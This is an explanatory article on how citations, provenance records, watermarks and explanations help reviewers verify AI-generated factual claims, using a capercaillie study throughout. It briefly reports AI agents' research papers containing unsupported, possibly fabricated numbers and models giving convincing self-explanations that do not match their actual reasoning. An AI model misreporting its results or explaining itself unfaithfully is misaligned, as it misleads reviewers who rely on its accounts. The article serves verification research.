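# Can annotation, provenance and explanations let reviewers verify factual claims made by AI systems?

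## What does it mean to check a factual claim made by an AI system?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text containing many factual statements, some of which are wrong. Developers therefore attach links, quoted passages, confidence labels, records of how the system produced the answer, and explanations of its reasoning to help people check the text. Employers and professional bodies increasingly hold the person who uses the text responsible for its accuracy. Whether the attached material helps that person depends on what they are trying to find out, because "checking a claim" covers several tasks that need different evidence.

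A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Training adjusts billions of numerical parameters. Whatever the model retains of its training texts is spread across those parameters, so nobody can look up the relevant passage in them. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This procedure produces both true and false sentences, and nothing in it links a sentence to a document. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) points out that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and invented titles when they gave references. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) notes that users are left to either accept a claim blindly or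 verify it themselves.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages related to the user's question, in a collection or on the web, and adds them to the model's input alongside the question. The model still writes token by token, but the passages now affect the probabilities, so it can paraphrase or copy them. Developers can also train or instruct it to mark each sentence with the number of a document. The model's parameters still influence the text, so a given sentence may come from the passages, from training or from a mixture of the two, and the finished text looks the same in each case. Some systems instead write the answer first and then search for a document to attach to it.

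### Truth, support and cause

A language model reported, as the "main finding" of a news article, that feeding predators cut nest predation of the capercaillie, a large ground-nesting grouse, from 53% to 22%. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used this claim in an experiment on how people check AI answers. The figures match *A surprisingly effective way to save the capercaillie*, an article by Sutherland, Bamber and Lambin (2025) about their own research. The three researchers had left deer carrion in the forest during the nesting season, on the theory that well-fed pine martens would not bother to hunt for eggs.

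A reviewer can ask whether the claim is true, whether the cited source supports it, and whether the source caused the model to write it. If the claim is about nests in the Cairngorms, its truth depends on what happened to those nests. The source supports the claim if the cited passage, read in context, states or implies it. Whether the source caused the model to write the claim depends on the model's computation, for instance on whether the model would have written the same sentence without the source.

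A source can support a claim that is false, as an example from capercaillie research shows. Bamber, Sutherland and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical evidence that diversionary feeding increases productivity in ground-nesting birds*, wrote that an earlier experiment had shown an 83% reduction in pine marten predation on artificial nests. Bamber, Kortland and colleagues (2024), who reported that experiment in *Evaluating diversionary feeding as a method to resolve conservation conflicts*, gave an 82.5% increase in nest survival instead. Their estimates for marten predation fell from 0.52 to 0.22, a reduction of about 58%. A chatbot that wrote "feeding cut marten predation by 83%" and cited the 2025 paper would be wrong, even though a journal article by the people who ran the experiment supported its claim.

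That was presumably a mistake, but in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes planting a falsehood on purpose. Germain posted an article on a personal website ranking the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with Germain in first place, and cited a South Dakota contest as evidence. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim. The page supported their answers and almost certainly caused them, since the story existed nowhere else.

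An answer can just as easily be true without support from its cited source. Wallat and colleagues imagine a system that answers "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document about Berlin's night-life, which is no use for checking the answer. A milder form of this problem seems to be common in practice. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports a test that the company Oumi ran for the New York Times on 4,326 Google searches. After Google moved its AI-written summaries to the Gemini 3 model, 91% of the answers were correct, but the linked pages did not fully support 56% of those correct answers. About half of all answers were therefore correct but not fully checkable from the links. Google objected that the test questions included errors and did not resemble real searches, and Oumi used its own AI model to judge the answers, so the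 exact figures are somewhat uncertain.

Whether a source contributed to a claim is separate from whether the claim is true and whether the source supports it. Suppose the system in the Berlin example cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The claim is true and the source supports it, but the model could have answered from training alone and then attached a document that agreed. The output would be the same either way. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and they reserve the term "faithful" for a citation whose source both supports the claim and contributed causally to it. A source can also shape an answer that it does not support. When asked about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google's system found the right tourism website but incorrectly named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

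### From "attributable" to atomic claims

The idea of judging support separately from truth goes back to a standard called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS, which Hannah Rashkin and colleagues published in its final form in 2023. Human judges decide whether a piece of generated text is fully attributable to a given source. Roughly, they ask whether a reader would agree with the statement if it began with "according to this source". A judge who knows nothing about grouse can compare two texts about them, whereas finding out whether a claim about grouse is true could require fieldwork. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* made a similar separation in 2022, when its human raters scored answers once for plausibility and again for whether the quoted evidence was enough to verify them.

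AIS gives only a yes or a no, which later researchers found too coarse. According to *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025), a successor called AttrScore also distinguishes sources that contradict a claim from sources that neither support nor contradict it. The same paper criticizes the AIS data for pairing generated text with whole documents, which gives readers little help in finding the relevant line. It instead tests whether each sentence in the source supports the generated text.

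Reviewers also need to split up the output, because a sentence like the capercaillie one makes several assertions, and a single verdict doesn't show which one failed. An atomic claim is a statement that makes one checkable assertion, usually obtained by splitting a longer sentence. Here are five, with what a reviewer would find in the news article and in the study behind it.

| Atomic claim | Sutherland and colleagues (news article) | Bamber and colleagues (2024 study) |
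|---|---|---|
| Researchers fed predators | Deer carrion, over eight weeks | About 10 kg per feeding station every two weeks |
| The nests were capercaillie nests | Artificial nests holding chicken eggs | 720 artificial nests holding hen's eggs |
| Without feeding, predators took 53% of nests | 53%, pine martens only | 52% for pine martens; 65% for all predators |
| With feeding, predators took 22% of nests | 22%, pine martens only | 22% for pine martens; 37% for all predators |
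| Feeding caused the fall | A "landscape-scale experiment" | Mostly random choice of fed sites, with fed and unfed sites swapped in the second year |

A reviewer can check whether anyone fed the predators by reading one sentence of the news article, and another sentence shows that the nests were not capercaillie nests. The percentages are harder to check. Both cover pine martens alone, so the claim exaggerates the effect on "nest predation" in general, which fell from 65% to 37% across all predators. The marten percentages are also estimates from a statistical model. A plain count from the 2024 study gives 170 of 360 nests (47%) at unfed sites and 98 of 360 (27%) at fed sites. To judge whether feeding caused the difference, a reviewer has to read the methods section, which explains that the researchers chose nearly all the fed sites at random and swapped the treatments between years, making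 other explanations unlikely.

None of these documents measures how many real capercaillie nests predators destroyed. The nearest evidence is the 2025 follow-up by Bamber and colleagues, who put cameras at the dust baths where hens bring their young. They estimated 1.90 chicks per hen by the end of the season in areas where predators were fed, compared with 0.82 where they were not. So the claim is wrong as worded, but there is good evidence for the practical idea behind it, that feeding predators helps capercaillie breed. A reviewer with only the news article could have found the wording problem but would have needed the study for the rest.

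### What a reviewer may have to work with

An annotation is information attached to a specific part of an output to help a reader interpret or check it. For the capercaillie claim, it might be the article's sentence on artificial nests, displayed beside the words "from 53% to 22%". The reviewer would not have to search for the passage and could quickly see that the claim omits the word "artificial", though a poorly chosen passage would hide the omission. An annotation can also be a confidence label or a warning that two sources disagree.

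Provenance is a record of where a document or claim came from and what people or programs did to it. Irons and colleagues describe their procedure in enough detail to write such a record for the capercaillie answer. A program converted the article from PDF to plain text, the model GPT-OSS:20B filled in five fields in response to a prompt, and a researcher checked the answers and shortened four of the fifteen in the set. From this record, a reviewer can tell which document to open and which steps could have introduced an error. The record does not show whether an error occurred, because the same steps can produce a right answer for one article and a wrong one for another.

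A process explanation describes how a model arrived at an output, such as which inputs or internal components influenced it. For example, a reviewer could delete the sentence containing "22%" from the article and run the model again to see whether the number changes, which would be evidence about what caused the output. Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, calls an explanation faithful when it matches the model's actual computation and truthful when it matches external facts or the source text. The two properties are independent. An entirely faithful explanation of the hot-dog answer would trace it to Germain's website, but the answer would still be false. A process explanation is mostly useful to a reviewer for diagnosing problems, since it can reveal that a number has no basis in the article.

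A self-explanation is a model's explanation of its own answer. For example, a model might write, "The article describes a field experiment in which predation fell from 53% to 22%, so this is the main finding." Such an explanation is easy to produce and read, and it may point the reviewer to the right paragraph. But the model generates it token by token, as it does the answer, and it can contain new errors. Herrera warns that language models can write explanations that convince readers but match neither the model's computation nor the facts. Wallat and colleagues count a citation as a self-explanation when the model generates it along with the answer, because the citation is then an unverified statement about where the answer came from.

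### Scoring the reviewer

To test whether annotation, provenance and explanations help reviewers, experimenters show people a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and record which ones they accept. The acceptance rate is the share of all answers that reviewers accept as correct. The error detection rate is the share of wrong answers that they mark as wrong. Overreliance means accepting AI output when it is wrong. Irons and colleagues also track when people reject correct output.

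Many studies first report overall accuracy, the share of all answers that the reviewer judges correctly, which can be very misleading. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers and 900 are right, close to the level in the test of Google's summaries. A reviewer who accepts every answer without reading it scores 90%, but has an error detection rate of zero and lets all 100 errors through. A diligent reviewer who catches 80 of the 100 errors but wrongly rejects 90 sound answers judges 810 + 80 = 890 answers correctly and scores 89%, a point lower. Yet only 20 errors remain among the 830 answers the diligent reviewer accepted, about 2.4% instead of 10%.

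The formula shows why. If *p* is the share of AI answers that are right, *r* the share of right answers the reviewer wrongly rejects, and *d* the error detection rate, then

$$\text{accuracy} = p(1-r) + (1-p)d.$$

When 90% of a system's claims are correct (*p* = 0.9), error detection has a weight of only 0.1 in its reviewers' overall accuracy. As the system improves, that accuracy becomes a weaker measure of whether reviewers catch its mistakes.

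The acceptance rate is also limited because it doesn't measure whether reviewers reject the answers that are wrong. Irons and colleagues made 30% of their answers wrong and treated 70% as the appropriate level of acceptance, which is a reasonable way to spot people who accept far too much or too little. But with the 90%-accurate system, a reviewer who rejected one answer in ten at random would match the target acceptance rate of 90% and catch only about a tenth of the errors.

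All these measures also depend on what the experimenters count as a wrong answer. Irons and colleagues asked participants to judge whether the source article supported each answer, and classed the capercaillie answer as correct. A participant who read carefully and rejected that answer because the nests were artificial, or because the figures covered only pine martens, would have been marked wrong.

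## What must an annotation contain for a reviewer to check the claim?

Two careful reviewers could disagree about the capercaillie answer because one checked the numbers and the other checked what the numbers measured. A good annotation prevents such disagreements by stating the exact claim, the evidence for it and the limits of that evidence. Many AI products attach only a link. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from the web. They found that most links worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often did not support the specific claims. A reader with only the link has to search each page for a sentence that may not be there.

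### The fields and the errors they expose

An annotation must specify its span, the exact words in the answer that it covers. The model's full capercaillie answer stated that feeding "reduced nest predation from 53% to 22%" and that it raised the number of chicks per hen by 130%. A citation at the end of that sentence could cover both statements or only the second. When Onweller and colleagues scored citations, they had to adopt a rule that a citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it. Marking spans removes this ambiguity and lets reviewers see which claims have no evidence. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character called Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The answer has five citations attached to the words "novel" and "the choice", but none attached to "three months", the information the user asked for.

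The words in a span often don't make a complete claim. In another example from the same paper, a system attaches a citation to the word "tallest", and the reader has to work out that the claim is "the emperor penguin is the tallest penguin in the world". Restoring a claim's context means rewriting it so that someone could check it without seeing the rest of the answer, replacing pronouns with names and including the relevant date, place and group. A program that does this badly will check a claim the answer never made, so the annotation should keep the original words beside the restored version.

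If an annotation points to a specific passage rather than the whole document, a reviewer can spot citations that are on topic but don't support the claim. If it quotes the passage verbatim, the reviewer can also spot distortion. For example, when a model writes "nest predation" and the quotation reads "predation rate of pine marten on artificial nests", the reviewer can see that the model dropped two qualifiers. A paraphrase by the same model could easily drop them again. A program can also confirm that a quotation is genuine by searching for it in the source.

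An annotation must identify the source's version because page numbers can differ between versions. The copy of the 2024 feeding study on the Cairngorms Connect website has the placeholder volume number "00" and pages numbered 1 to 11, so the journal's final version may have no "page 6". The source's date helps reviewers spot outdated claims. In 2024, Bamber and colleagues cautioned that better nest survival might not mean more surviving chicks, and called for monitoring. A chatbot could have cited them to support the claim that nobody knew whether feeding raised chick numbers in Scotland. That claim was out of date by 26 June 2025, when the University of St Andrews announced in *Capercaillie brood numbers soar with humane predator strategy* (2025) that brood numbers had doubled in the areas with feeding.

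Context that limits the claim includes the population, period, definitions and any hedges, and it often appears far from the sentence that gives the number. In the feeding study, a nest counted as predated if a predator damaged or removed any of its hen's eggs within 28 days. A reader might reasonably have assumed that only the loss of the whole clutch counted. The experiment also took place in years when voles were scarce, so the researchers expected predators to take more nests than usual.

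An annotation that includes contrary evidence lets reviewers detect selective citation. A program that searches for passages resembling the claim may miss this evidence, so finding it usually requires a separate search.

The last field is a status, such as supported, contradicted or not found. "Not found" should mean that somebody looked for evidence, and systems need a separate label for claims that nobody checked. According to Google Cloud's developer documentation, Google's grounding checker, which compares an answer with supplied texts, skips claims it classifies as not needing a check. An interface that displayed those claims without a warning mark could suggest that they had passed.

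Here is the full annotation for the first half of the capercaillie answer.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Span | Characters 0 to 97 of the answer, ending with "22%" |
| Restored claim | Feeding carrion to predators in the Cairngorms reduced predation of capercaillie nests from 53% to 22% |
| Pointer | News article, first sentence of the paragraph that begins "Through this landscape-scale experiment" |
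| Quotation | "predation rate of pine marten on artificial nests fell from 53% to 22%" |
| Version and date | The Conversation, 4 July 2025; underlying study, early online version, June 2024 |
| Population | 720 artificial nests holding hen's eggs, across 600 square kilometres |
| Period | Up to 28 days per nest, between late April and 1 July, in 2021 and 2022 |
| Definitions | "Predation" means at least one hen's egg damaged or removed; both percentages cover pine martens only |
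| Hedge | The study treats the benefit to capercaillie as conditional on real nests behaving like artificial ones |
| Contrary evidence | For all predators the fall was from 65% to 37%; plain counts for martens give 47% and 27% |
| Status | Numbers supported; "nest predation" too broad as worded |

With this annotation, a reviewer can correct the claim to "feeding reduced pine marten predation on artificial nests from 53% to 22%" in under a minute. But the annotation is many times longer than the claim, which is too long to read for every sentence of a report. A sensible display would show the quotation and the status, and open the rest on a click.

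### Claims that need their arithmetic

Suppose the answer had instead said that predation fell by 31 percentage points, or about 58%. Neither figure appears in the news article. A program that searched for them would return "not found", although both follow from the two numbers that are there:

$$53 - 22 = 31, \qquad \frac{53 - 22}{53} \approx 0.58.$$

The annotation for a derived claim needs each input with its own pointer, along with the formula and the rounding. Without the formula, a reviewer could miss that a model had written "31%" for a difference of 31 percentage points, or had divided that difference by 22 and reported a change of 141%.

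Displaying the inputs also lets a reviewer see how much the result depends on them. The study's own estimate for unfed sites is 52%, which makes the fall 30 points but leaves the relative fall at 58%. The plain counts give a fall of 20 points, or 42%, which is closer to the study's discussion, where marten predation is described as "almost halved". The "58%" also looks much more exact than the evidence behind it, because the statistical estimates have wide intervals, from 40% to 64% at unfed sites and from 15% to 32% at fed ones.

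Human authors leave out their arithmetic too. Sutherland and colleagues report a 130% increase in chicks per hen, but the same sentence gives 1.9 chicks in fed areas and "half that" in unfed areas, which would be a 100% increase. The estimates in their follow-up study, 1.90 and 0.82, give 132%, so the percentage is about right and "half" is loose. The 2024 study reports that predicted nest survival rises from 0.406 to 0.744 in its results section, but to 0.733 in its discussion. Those figures imply increases of 83.3% and 80.5%, while the paper reports 82.5%. The differences are small, but a reviewer could not reproduce the published percentage from these figures, and would need a log of the calculation to find out why.

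### How systems produce annotations

When a system cites while writing, the model receives numbered passages as input and predicts citation markers such as "[2]" along with the words of its answer. *C²-Cite* (2026) describes this single pass as efficient, but the result depends on how well the model follows the required format. The procedure does not compare the finished sentence with the passage it cites.

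Other systems write first and search for support afterwards. A program splits the draft into claims, turns each claim into a search query, retrieves candidate passages and tests whether any of them supports the claim. It then attaches the best one or marks the claim as unsupported. This works on any text, including text written by a person or by a model the developer cannot modify. However, it requires an extra stage of computation, and a citation added this way does not show where the model got the claim. Some tools trace the finished answer back through the model's internal signals instead of running a new search.

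Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* documents a commercial service for the second stage. A developer submits an answer and a set of source texts, and the service returns the position of each claim, the passages that support it and an overall support score from 0 to 1. If the developer raises the threshold for accepting a citation, the service returns fewer but stronger citations.

A third approach selects short passages from the source before the model writes anything. The system arranges them into a plan, with a few passages per sentence, and the model writes each sentence from the passages assigned to it. Aviv Slobodkin and colleagues published a method of this kind in 2024. The assigned passages serve as the annotation and are usually short, so a reviewer has little to read. But if the system drops a qualification during selection, neither the model nor the reviewer will see it.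 For example, the system might keep the article's sentence on percentages and drop the one explaining that the nests held chicken eggs.

For numbers, a system can give the model a data table with named cells and have it write placeholders instead of values, for example "Feeding reduced marten predation from {unfed} to {fed}". An ordinary program then inserts 52% and 22%, and each number keeps a link to its cell. A placeholder can also hold a formula, for claims calculated from the table. The model cannot mistype a value this way, but it can still choose the wrong cell or describe the right one incorrectly, such as by writing "nest predation" for "marten predation". The table itself may also contain errors.

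### Interfaces that return pointers

Developers use commercial models through application programming interfaces (APIs), which accept a request from a program and return a structured reply. Several APIs now include citation data in their replies, but they differ greatly in how directly that data leads a reviewer to the evidence.

Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes citations that locate a passage by its character positions. The developer sends the documents with the question and turns citations on. Software divides each document into sentences, the smallest units the model can cite. The answer comes back in blocks, and each block can carry a list of citations. Each citation gives the quoted text, the document's number and title, and the positions where the passage starts and ends. For a document that reads "The grass is green. The sky is blue.", a claim about the sky points to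 characters 20 to 36, counting from zero. The model produces only a compact reference, which software converts into the quotation and its location, so the quotation should match the document exactly.

The pointer for a PDF gives only page numbers, and the model cannot cite a scanned PDF without extractable text. A developer can record a document's date and version in a separate context field, but the model cannot cite that field. Developers who extract a set of fields from a document have to check that every field has a value and a citation, because Anthropic guarantees neither.

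For web searches, Google and OpenAI give exact positions in the answer but identify the source only as a whole page. Google Cloud's *GroundingMetadata* lists the start and end of each supported segment of the answer, along with the source's address, title and domain. It also has a field for the system's confidence that the source supports the claim, but that field has been empty since Gemini 2.5. OpenAI's web search returns character positions in the answer and the source's address and title.

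| Interface | Location in the answer | Location in the source | Passage included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, plain text | Separate block | Character range | Yes |
| Anthropic, PDF | Separate block | Page range | Yes |
| Google Cloud, web search | Byte range | Address, title and domain | No |
| Google Cloud, developer's own data | Byte range | Address and title | Retrieved text |
| OpenAI, web search | Character range | Address and title | No |
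| OpenAI, uploaded file | Insertion point | File name and identifier | No |

These pointers break easily. Google counts positions in bytes, and an en dash is one character but three bytes in the usual encoding. A program that confuses the two units will highlight the wrong words from the first dash onwards. A character range in a source is valid only for the exact text the developer submitted. If the developer later removes a photo caption from the capercaillie article, every position after the caption shifts.

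Sentence-level pointers would have worked fairly well on that article. The sentence with the percentages includes the words "pine marten" and "artificial", so a reviewer would have seen both missing qualifiers. The article mentions the chicken eggs in the previous paragraph, outside the quotation.

### Coverage, correctness and cost

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing while writing with citing afterwards on four datasets, which they adapted so that both approaches could run on each. Seven of the eight methods used the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Their correctness score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the system's citations that match the reference answers) and recall (the share of the reference citations that the system produced). Coverage is the share of the reference citations that appear in the response.

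| Dataset | While writing: correctness | While writing: coverage | Afterwards: correctness | Afterwards: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALCE (general questions) | 21% | 37% | 42% | 75% |
| LongBench-Cite (long documents) | 12% | 65% | 12% | 78% |
| REASONS (scientific papers) | 27% | 97% | 26% | 99% |
| FEVER (short factual claims) | 94% | 27% | 75% | 74% |

Citing after writing had higher coverage than citing while writing on every dataset, by the widest margins on ALCE and FEVER. Citing while writing had a clear advantage only in correctness on FEVER. Two library staff also examined 100 outputs for each combination of method and dataset. They judged every claim properly supported in 78% of outputs when the system cited afterwards, and in 69% when it cited while writing.

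The paper defines coverage and recall in almost the same way, but if they were the same, its FEVER result for citing while writing would be impossible. With a recall of 27%, the harmonic mean of precision and recall could be at most 43%, well short of the reported 94%. Coverage must therefore measure something else, so the results are better for comparing methods than for predicting how many claims a reader will find cited. They may well also understate how reliably current models follow citation formats, because the models of late 2026 are far stronger than an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024.

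Retrieval made a bigger difference than timing. With a search component, the model's correctness on FEVER rose from 27% to 77% when it cited while writing, and its coverage on LongBench-Cite rose from 11% to 58%. A developer with a limited budget should probably improve the search first.

The two comparisons seem to conflict on which approach is more efficient. *C²-Cite*, which presents a method for citing while writing, treats a single pass as more efficient than the two-stage route. Saxena, Padia and colleagues found moderate delays for citing afterwards and substantially longer ones for the advanced methods that cite while writing. Their advanced method probably takes longer because, besides inserting markers, it retrieves evidence, writes out intermediate reasoning and runs an extra step to make sure that citations are complete. Plain markers add little overhead. In Anthropic's interface,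 for instance, citations slightly increase the input, and developers don't pay for the quoted text as output.

Searching afterwards also lets a system try again when the first search fails. *ReCite* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that adds references to draft paragraphs of computer science papers. One component marks where a citation is needed, another infers its purpose and writes search terms, and a third searches the Semantic Scholar database and assesses whether any result supports the claim. If none does, the third component diagnoses the failure, rewrites the search terms and tries again. Because every candidate comes from the database, the system cannot invent a paper, but it can still pick one that does not support the claim.

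On 200 test paragraphs, ReCite scored 39% on a strict measure that counted a citation as correct only if it was in the right position and matched the paper the original authors had cited. The best general-purpose model in the comparison, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored 33%. When a judge model also accepted suitable substitutes, ReCite scored 55%. Huang and colleagues credit all three components, but their tests suggest that verification contributed the least. In a version of the system that scored 37.5% on the strict measure, replacing the trained search planner with the untrained base model lowered the score to 15.8%. Replacing the trained component that verifies and retries with the base model lowered it only to 36.3%.

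ReCite's verifier also reads only titles, abstracts and publication details. The abstract of the 2024 feeding study gives the 82.5% increase in nest survival but not the 52% or 22% figures. A checker like this could confirm that the study is relevant to the capercaillie claim, but it could not confirm the numbers or supply the passage a human reviewer needs.

### ProvenanceTrace

*ProvenanceTrace* (Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) describes a three-layer system from the company Domyn that tries to attach evidence to every atomic claim in an output. The system is designed for banks and other firms that must justify decisions to auditors.

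The data layer stores all potential evidence in a common format, one record per line. A record can be a piece of a document, a reply from a software tool or a step taken by an AI agent (a model that uses tools to carry out a task).

The index and retrieval layer finds candidate evidence. It takes names and keywords from the user's question and the model's answer, looks them up in an index and checks that they occur in the retrieved text. It then ranks the candidates by word overlap and by similarity of sentence structure and meaning, and keeps a small set for each claim.

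The claim verification layer splits the answer into atomic claims and compares each with its evidence. In the paper's example, a sentence about a company's revenue and net income in the fourth quarter of 2025 becomes two claims, both of which state the quarter. Neither names the company, so a reviewer who saw either claim alone would still have to look it up. The system compares ordinary claims with their evidence by meaning. For numerical claims, it converts the figures into structured records and checks that value, unit and scale agree, which should catch a confusion of millions with billions. A specialized language model rechecks any claim that seems unsupported.

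The developers tested the system on financial advice and general knowledge. In 840 financial runs, eight agents gathered market data and produced investment recommendations. In 723 general-knowledge runs, a model answered questions such as when World War II began, with Wikipedia as the evidence.

| Result | Financial advice | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting evidence among the top five results | 91.3% | 72.7% |
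| Claims checked | 23,093 | 3,082 |
| Claims marked as supported | 87.4% | 69.6% |
| Average time per run | 85 seconds | 161 seconds |

A financial run produced about 27 claims on average, and the system flagged three or four of them. A reviewer could manage that many if the flags are accurate, but the test cannot show whether they are. A language model made by Domyn judged both the evidence and the claims, and the developers have not yet compared its verdicts with human ones or run a competing system on the same material.

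Saxena, Sarmah and Pasquali count every unsupported claim as a hallucination, which gives a rate of 30.4% on general knowledge. Failed searches probably account for much of that rate. The system found supporting evidence among its top five results only 72.7% of the time, which they attribute to the size and noise of the Wikipedia collection. "Not found in five passages" would be a more accurate status for the unsupported claims.

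The financial score has a different weakness. Its evidence is the agents' own data and logs, which include text the agents wrote. If one agent misreads an earnings report and another repeats the error in the final advice, the claim will match the first agent's note, and the system could mark it as supported. To catch the error, a reviewer would need the pointer to lead back to the original report.

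### Missing sources and missing facts

All these methods attach evidence to sentences that the model wrote, so they cannot flag a relevant source that the system never retrieved. A system that retrieved only the news article on capercaillie could give an accurate quotation, pointer and date for every claim, and the reviewer would still not learn that predation by all predators fell by a smaller proportion.

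Facts that the model left out are just as hard to see. The article reports that the number of chicks in each brood declined at the same rate in fed and unfed areas, which suggests that feeding protected nests but did little for chicks after they hatched. A land manager deciding when to put out carrion would want to know this, but the model's answer omits it, so there is no span for an annotation to cover. Scores based on the written claims also miss omissions. Google Cloud's support score roughly measures the share of an answer's claims that have support, so an answer consisting of one well-supported sentence can get full marks however much it omits.

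Some interfaces partly help. OpenAI can return every web address the model consulted, often more than it cited, and Google Cloud returns the search queries. A reviewer can open the pages the model read but did not cite, or notice that no query mentioned badgers or foxes. A source that none of the queries turned up will be missing from both the consulted addresses and the citations. To find it, the reviewer has to run a separate search or know the subject well enough to notice that it is missing.

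## What can a record of how an output was made show?

Besides the list of pages a model consulted, an AI system can record the user's request, the model's name and version, the data files it opened, the code it ran and any later edits. Some of these details describe the provenance of a document, meaning who or what made it, with which tool, and whether anyone altered it afterwards. Others describe the provenance of a claim, meaning the data and steps that produced a particular statement.

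Suppose an AI agent writes a 20-page report on capercaillie conservation that includes the sentence "feeding reduced marten predation by 58%". The report's provenance might show that a company's model generated it on 3 November and an employee edited page 4 the next day. The claim's provenance might show that the agent took 53% and 22% from a news article and calculated the relative fall. A reviewer could repeat the calculation using the claim's provenance, but the report's provenance would not help them check the 58%.

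PROV, a general standard described in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026), can hold both kinds of information. It represents provenance as entities, activities and agents. An entity can be a whole report or a single number, an activity can be an edit or the division of one number by another, and an agent can be a person or a program. However, the techniques companies use to mark AI output mostly deal with whole documents.

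### Signatures and watermarks

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, publishes a standard for signed records that accompany a file. Software that creates or edits the file writes this record, called a manifest, which can list the tool, the time and the edits. The software also computes a hash of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one character, and stores it in the manifest. It signs the manifest with a private key, a number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to a named organization.

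A reader's program checks the signature, recomputes the hash and compares it with the stored one. If both checks succeed, the reader knows that the organization's key signed this manifest and that the file has not changed since. If someone had edited "22%" to "12%" in a signed PDF, the hashes would differ.

Neither check involves the meaning of the text. If a model writes "nest predation" where it should write "marten predation on artificial nests", the company's signature on the file is still valid. A valid signature on Germain's hot-dog article would have correctly shown that Germain published it, even though the ranking was invented. The manifest can also contain false statements, because the signature shows only who vouched for them. The manifest is usually lost when someone copies a paragraph from a signed PDF into an email.

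A watermark survives copying because it is in the choice of words. In one common method, a program uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to divide the model's vocabulary into two random halves before each new token. It then slightly raises the probability of every token in one half. Readers notice nothing, but a detector with the key can work out which half the program favored at each step and count how many tokens came from the favored half.

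Ordinary text of 200 tokens contains about 100 favored tokens by chance. If the watermark raises the share to 65%, the text contains about 130, which fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary texts of that length would reach. A 20-token sentence with the same share contains 13 favored tokens, which about 13% of ordinary sentences of that length would reach. Factual sentences are even harder to mark, because a model has only one good next word after "The capital of Germany is". A watermark can therefore suggest that a model wrote most of a page, but it can rarely show that the model wrote a particular claim.

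Combining signed records with watermarks helps, but an attacker can remove the signed record and then modify the text, according to a European Commission (2026) study. If someone changed "22%" to "2%" in a watermarked paragraph, nearly every other token would stay in place, so a detector would still attribute the paragraph to the model, including a number the model never wrote.

### The European duty to mark AI output

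Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the organizations that put AI systems on the market, to mark the synthetic audio, images, video or text that their systems generate. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, this output must be "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The marks must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible.

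The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. An amending law called the Digital Omnibus gave systems already on the market until 2 December. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, describes this as the law's only extension for Article 50. The duty now applies to both old and new systems. A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers can comply for text. According to the trade publication PPC Land, the code requires an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, but states that the watermark may be less reliable in such text.

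Providers do not have to mark source code, very short sequences of characters, or output that only other machines will process. Systems that help with standard editing are also exempt, and some business and industrial uses fall under a narrow exemption. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2026), marks that users cannot perceive may satisfy Article 50(2), so a reader may need a detection tool to find one.

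A separate rule requires visible labels on AI-generated text that organizations publish to inform people about matters of public interest. It does not apply if a person with relevant knowledge has reviewed the substance of the text, not just the spelling, or if a responsible editor has control over it. An unlabeled article could therefore come from a human writer, a model whose work somebody reviewed, or a publisher who ignored the rule.

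Article 50(2) does not require providers to make outputs accurate or to disclose which data or sources a claim came from. A provider could comply fully while putting the same mark on a right answer and a wrong one. A reviewer who finds the mark learns to treat the text with the care appropriate to AI output, but still has to check it by other means.

### Matching numbers to the runs that produced them

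When an agent analyzes data, there may be no outside document for it to cite. The evidence for a number is then in the run log, the files that the agent's programs wrote as they worked. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) used such files to check the numbers in research papers by AI agents. The papers came from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each tackled fifteen open problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. A judge model passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity. Commentators often call such failures fabrication, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues asked whether the unsupported numbers were invented or were genuine results attached to the wrong experiment.

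Their checker is an ordinary program with no language model. It extracts the numbers that have a decimal point, percent sign or exponent, and searches the result files for values that round to them. For example, a reported 0.8749 matches 0.87487 in a log. The program ignores the agent's own prose and code, because a number appearing there does not show that an experiment produced it.

A matching value is weak evidence, since one run can produce thousands of numbers. The value 0.1000 appeared 24 times in one agent's files. The checker therefore compares the words around the number in the paper, *C*, with the words that label the entry in the file, *E*:

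$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The score rises with the number of shared words and falls when the label is long and generic. For example, suppose the sentence has nine distinct words and the label has seven, and they share four. Together they have twelve distinct words, so the score is 4/(√12 × √9), or about 0.38. The best-matching entry must score at least 0.12.

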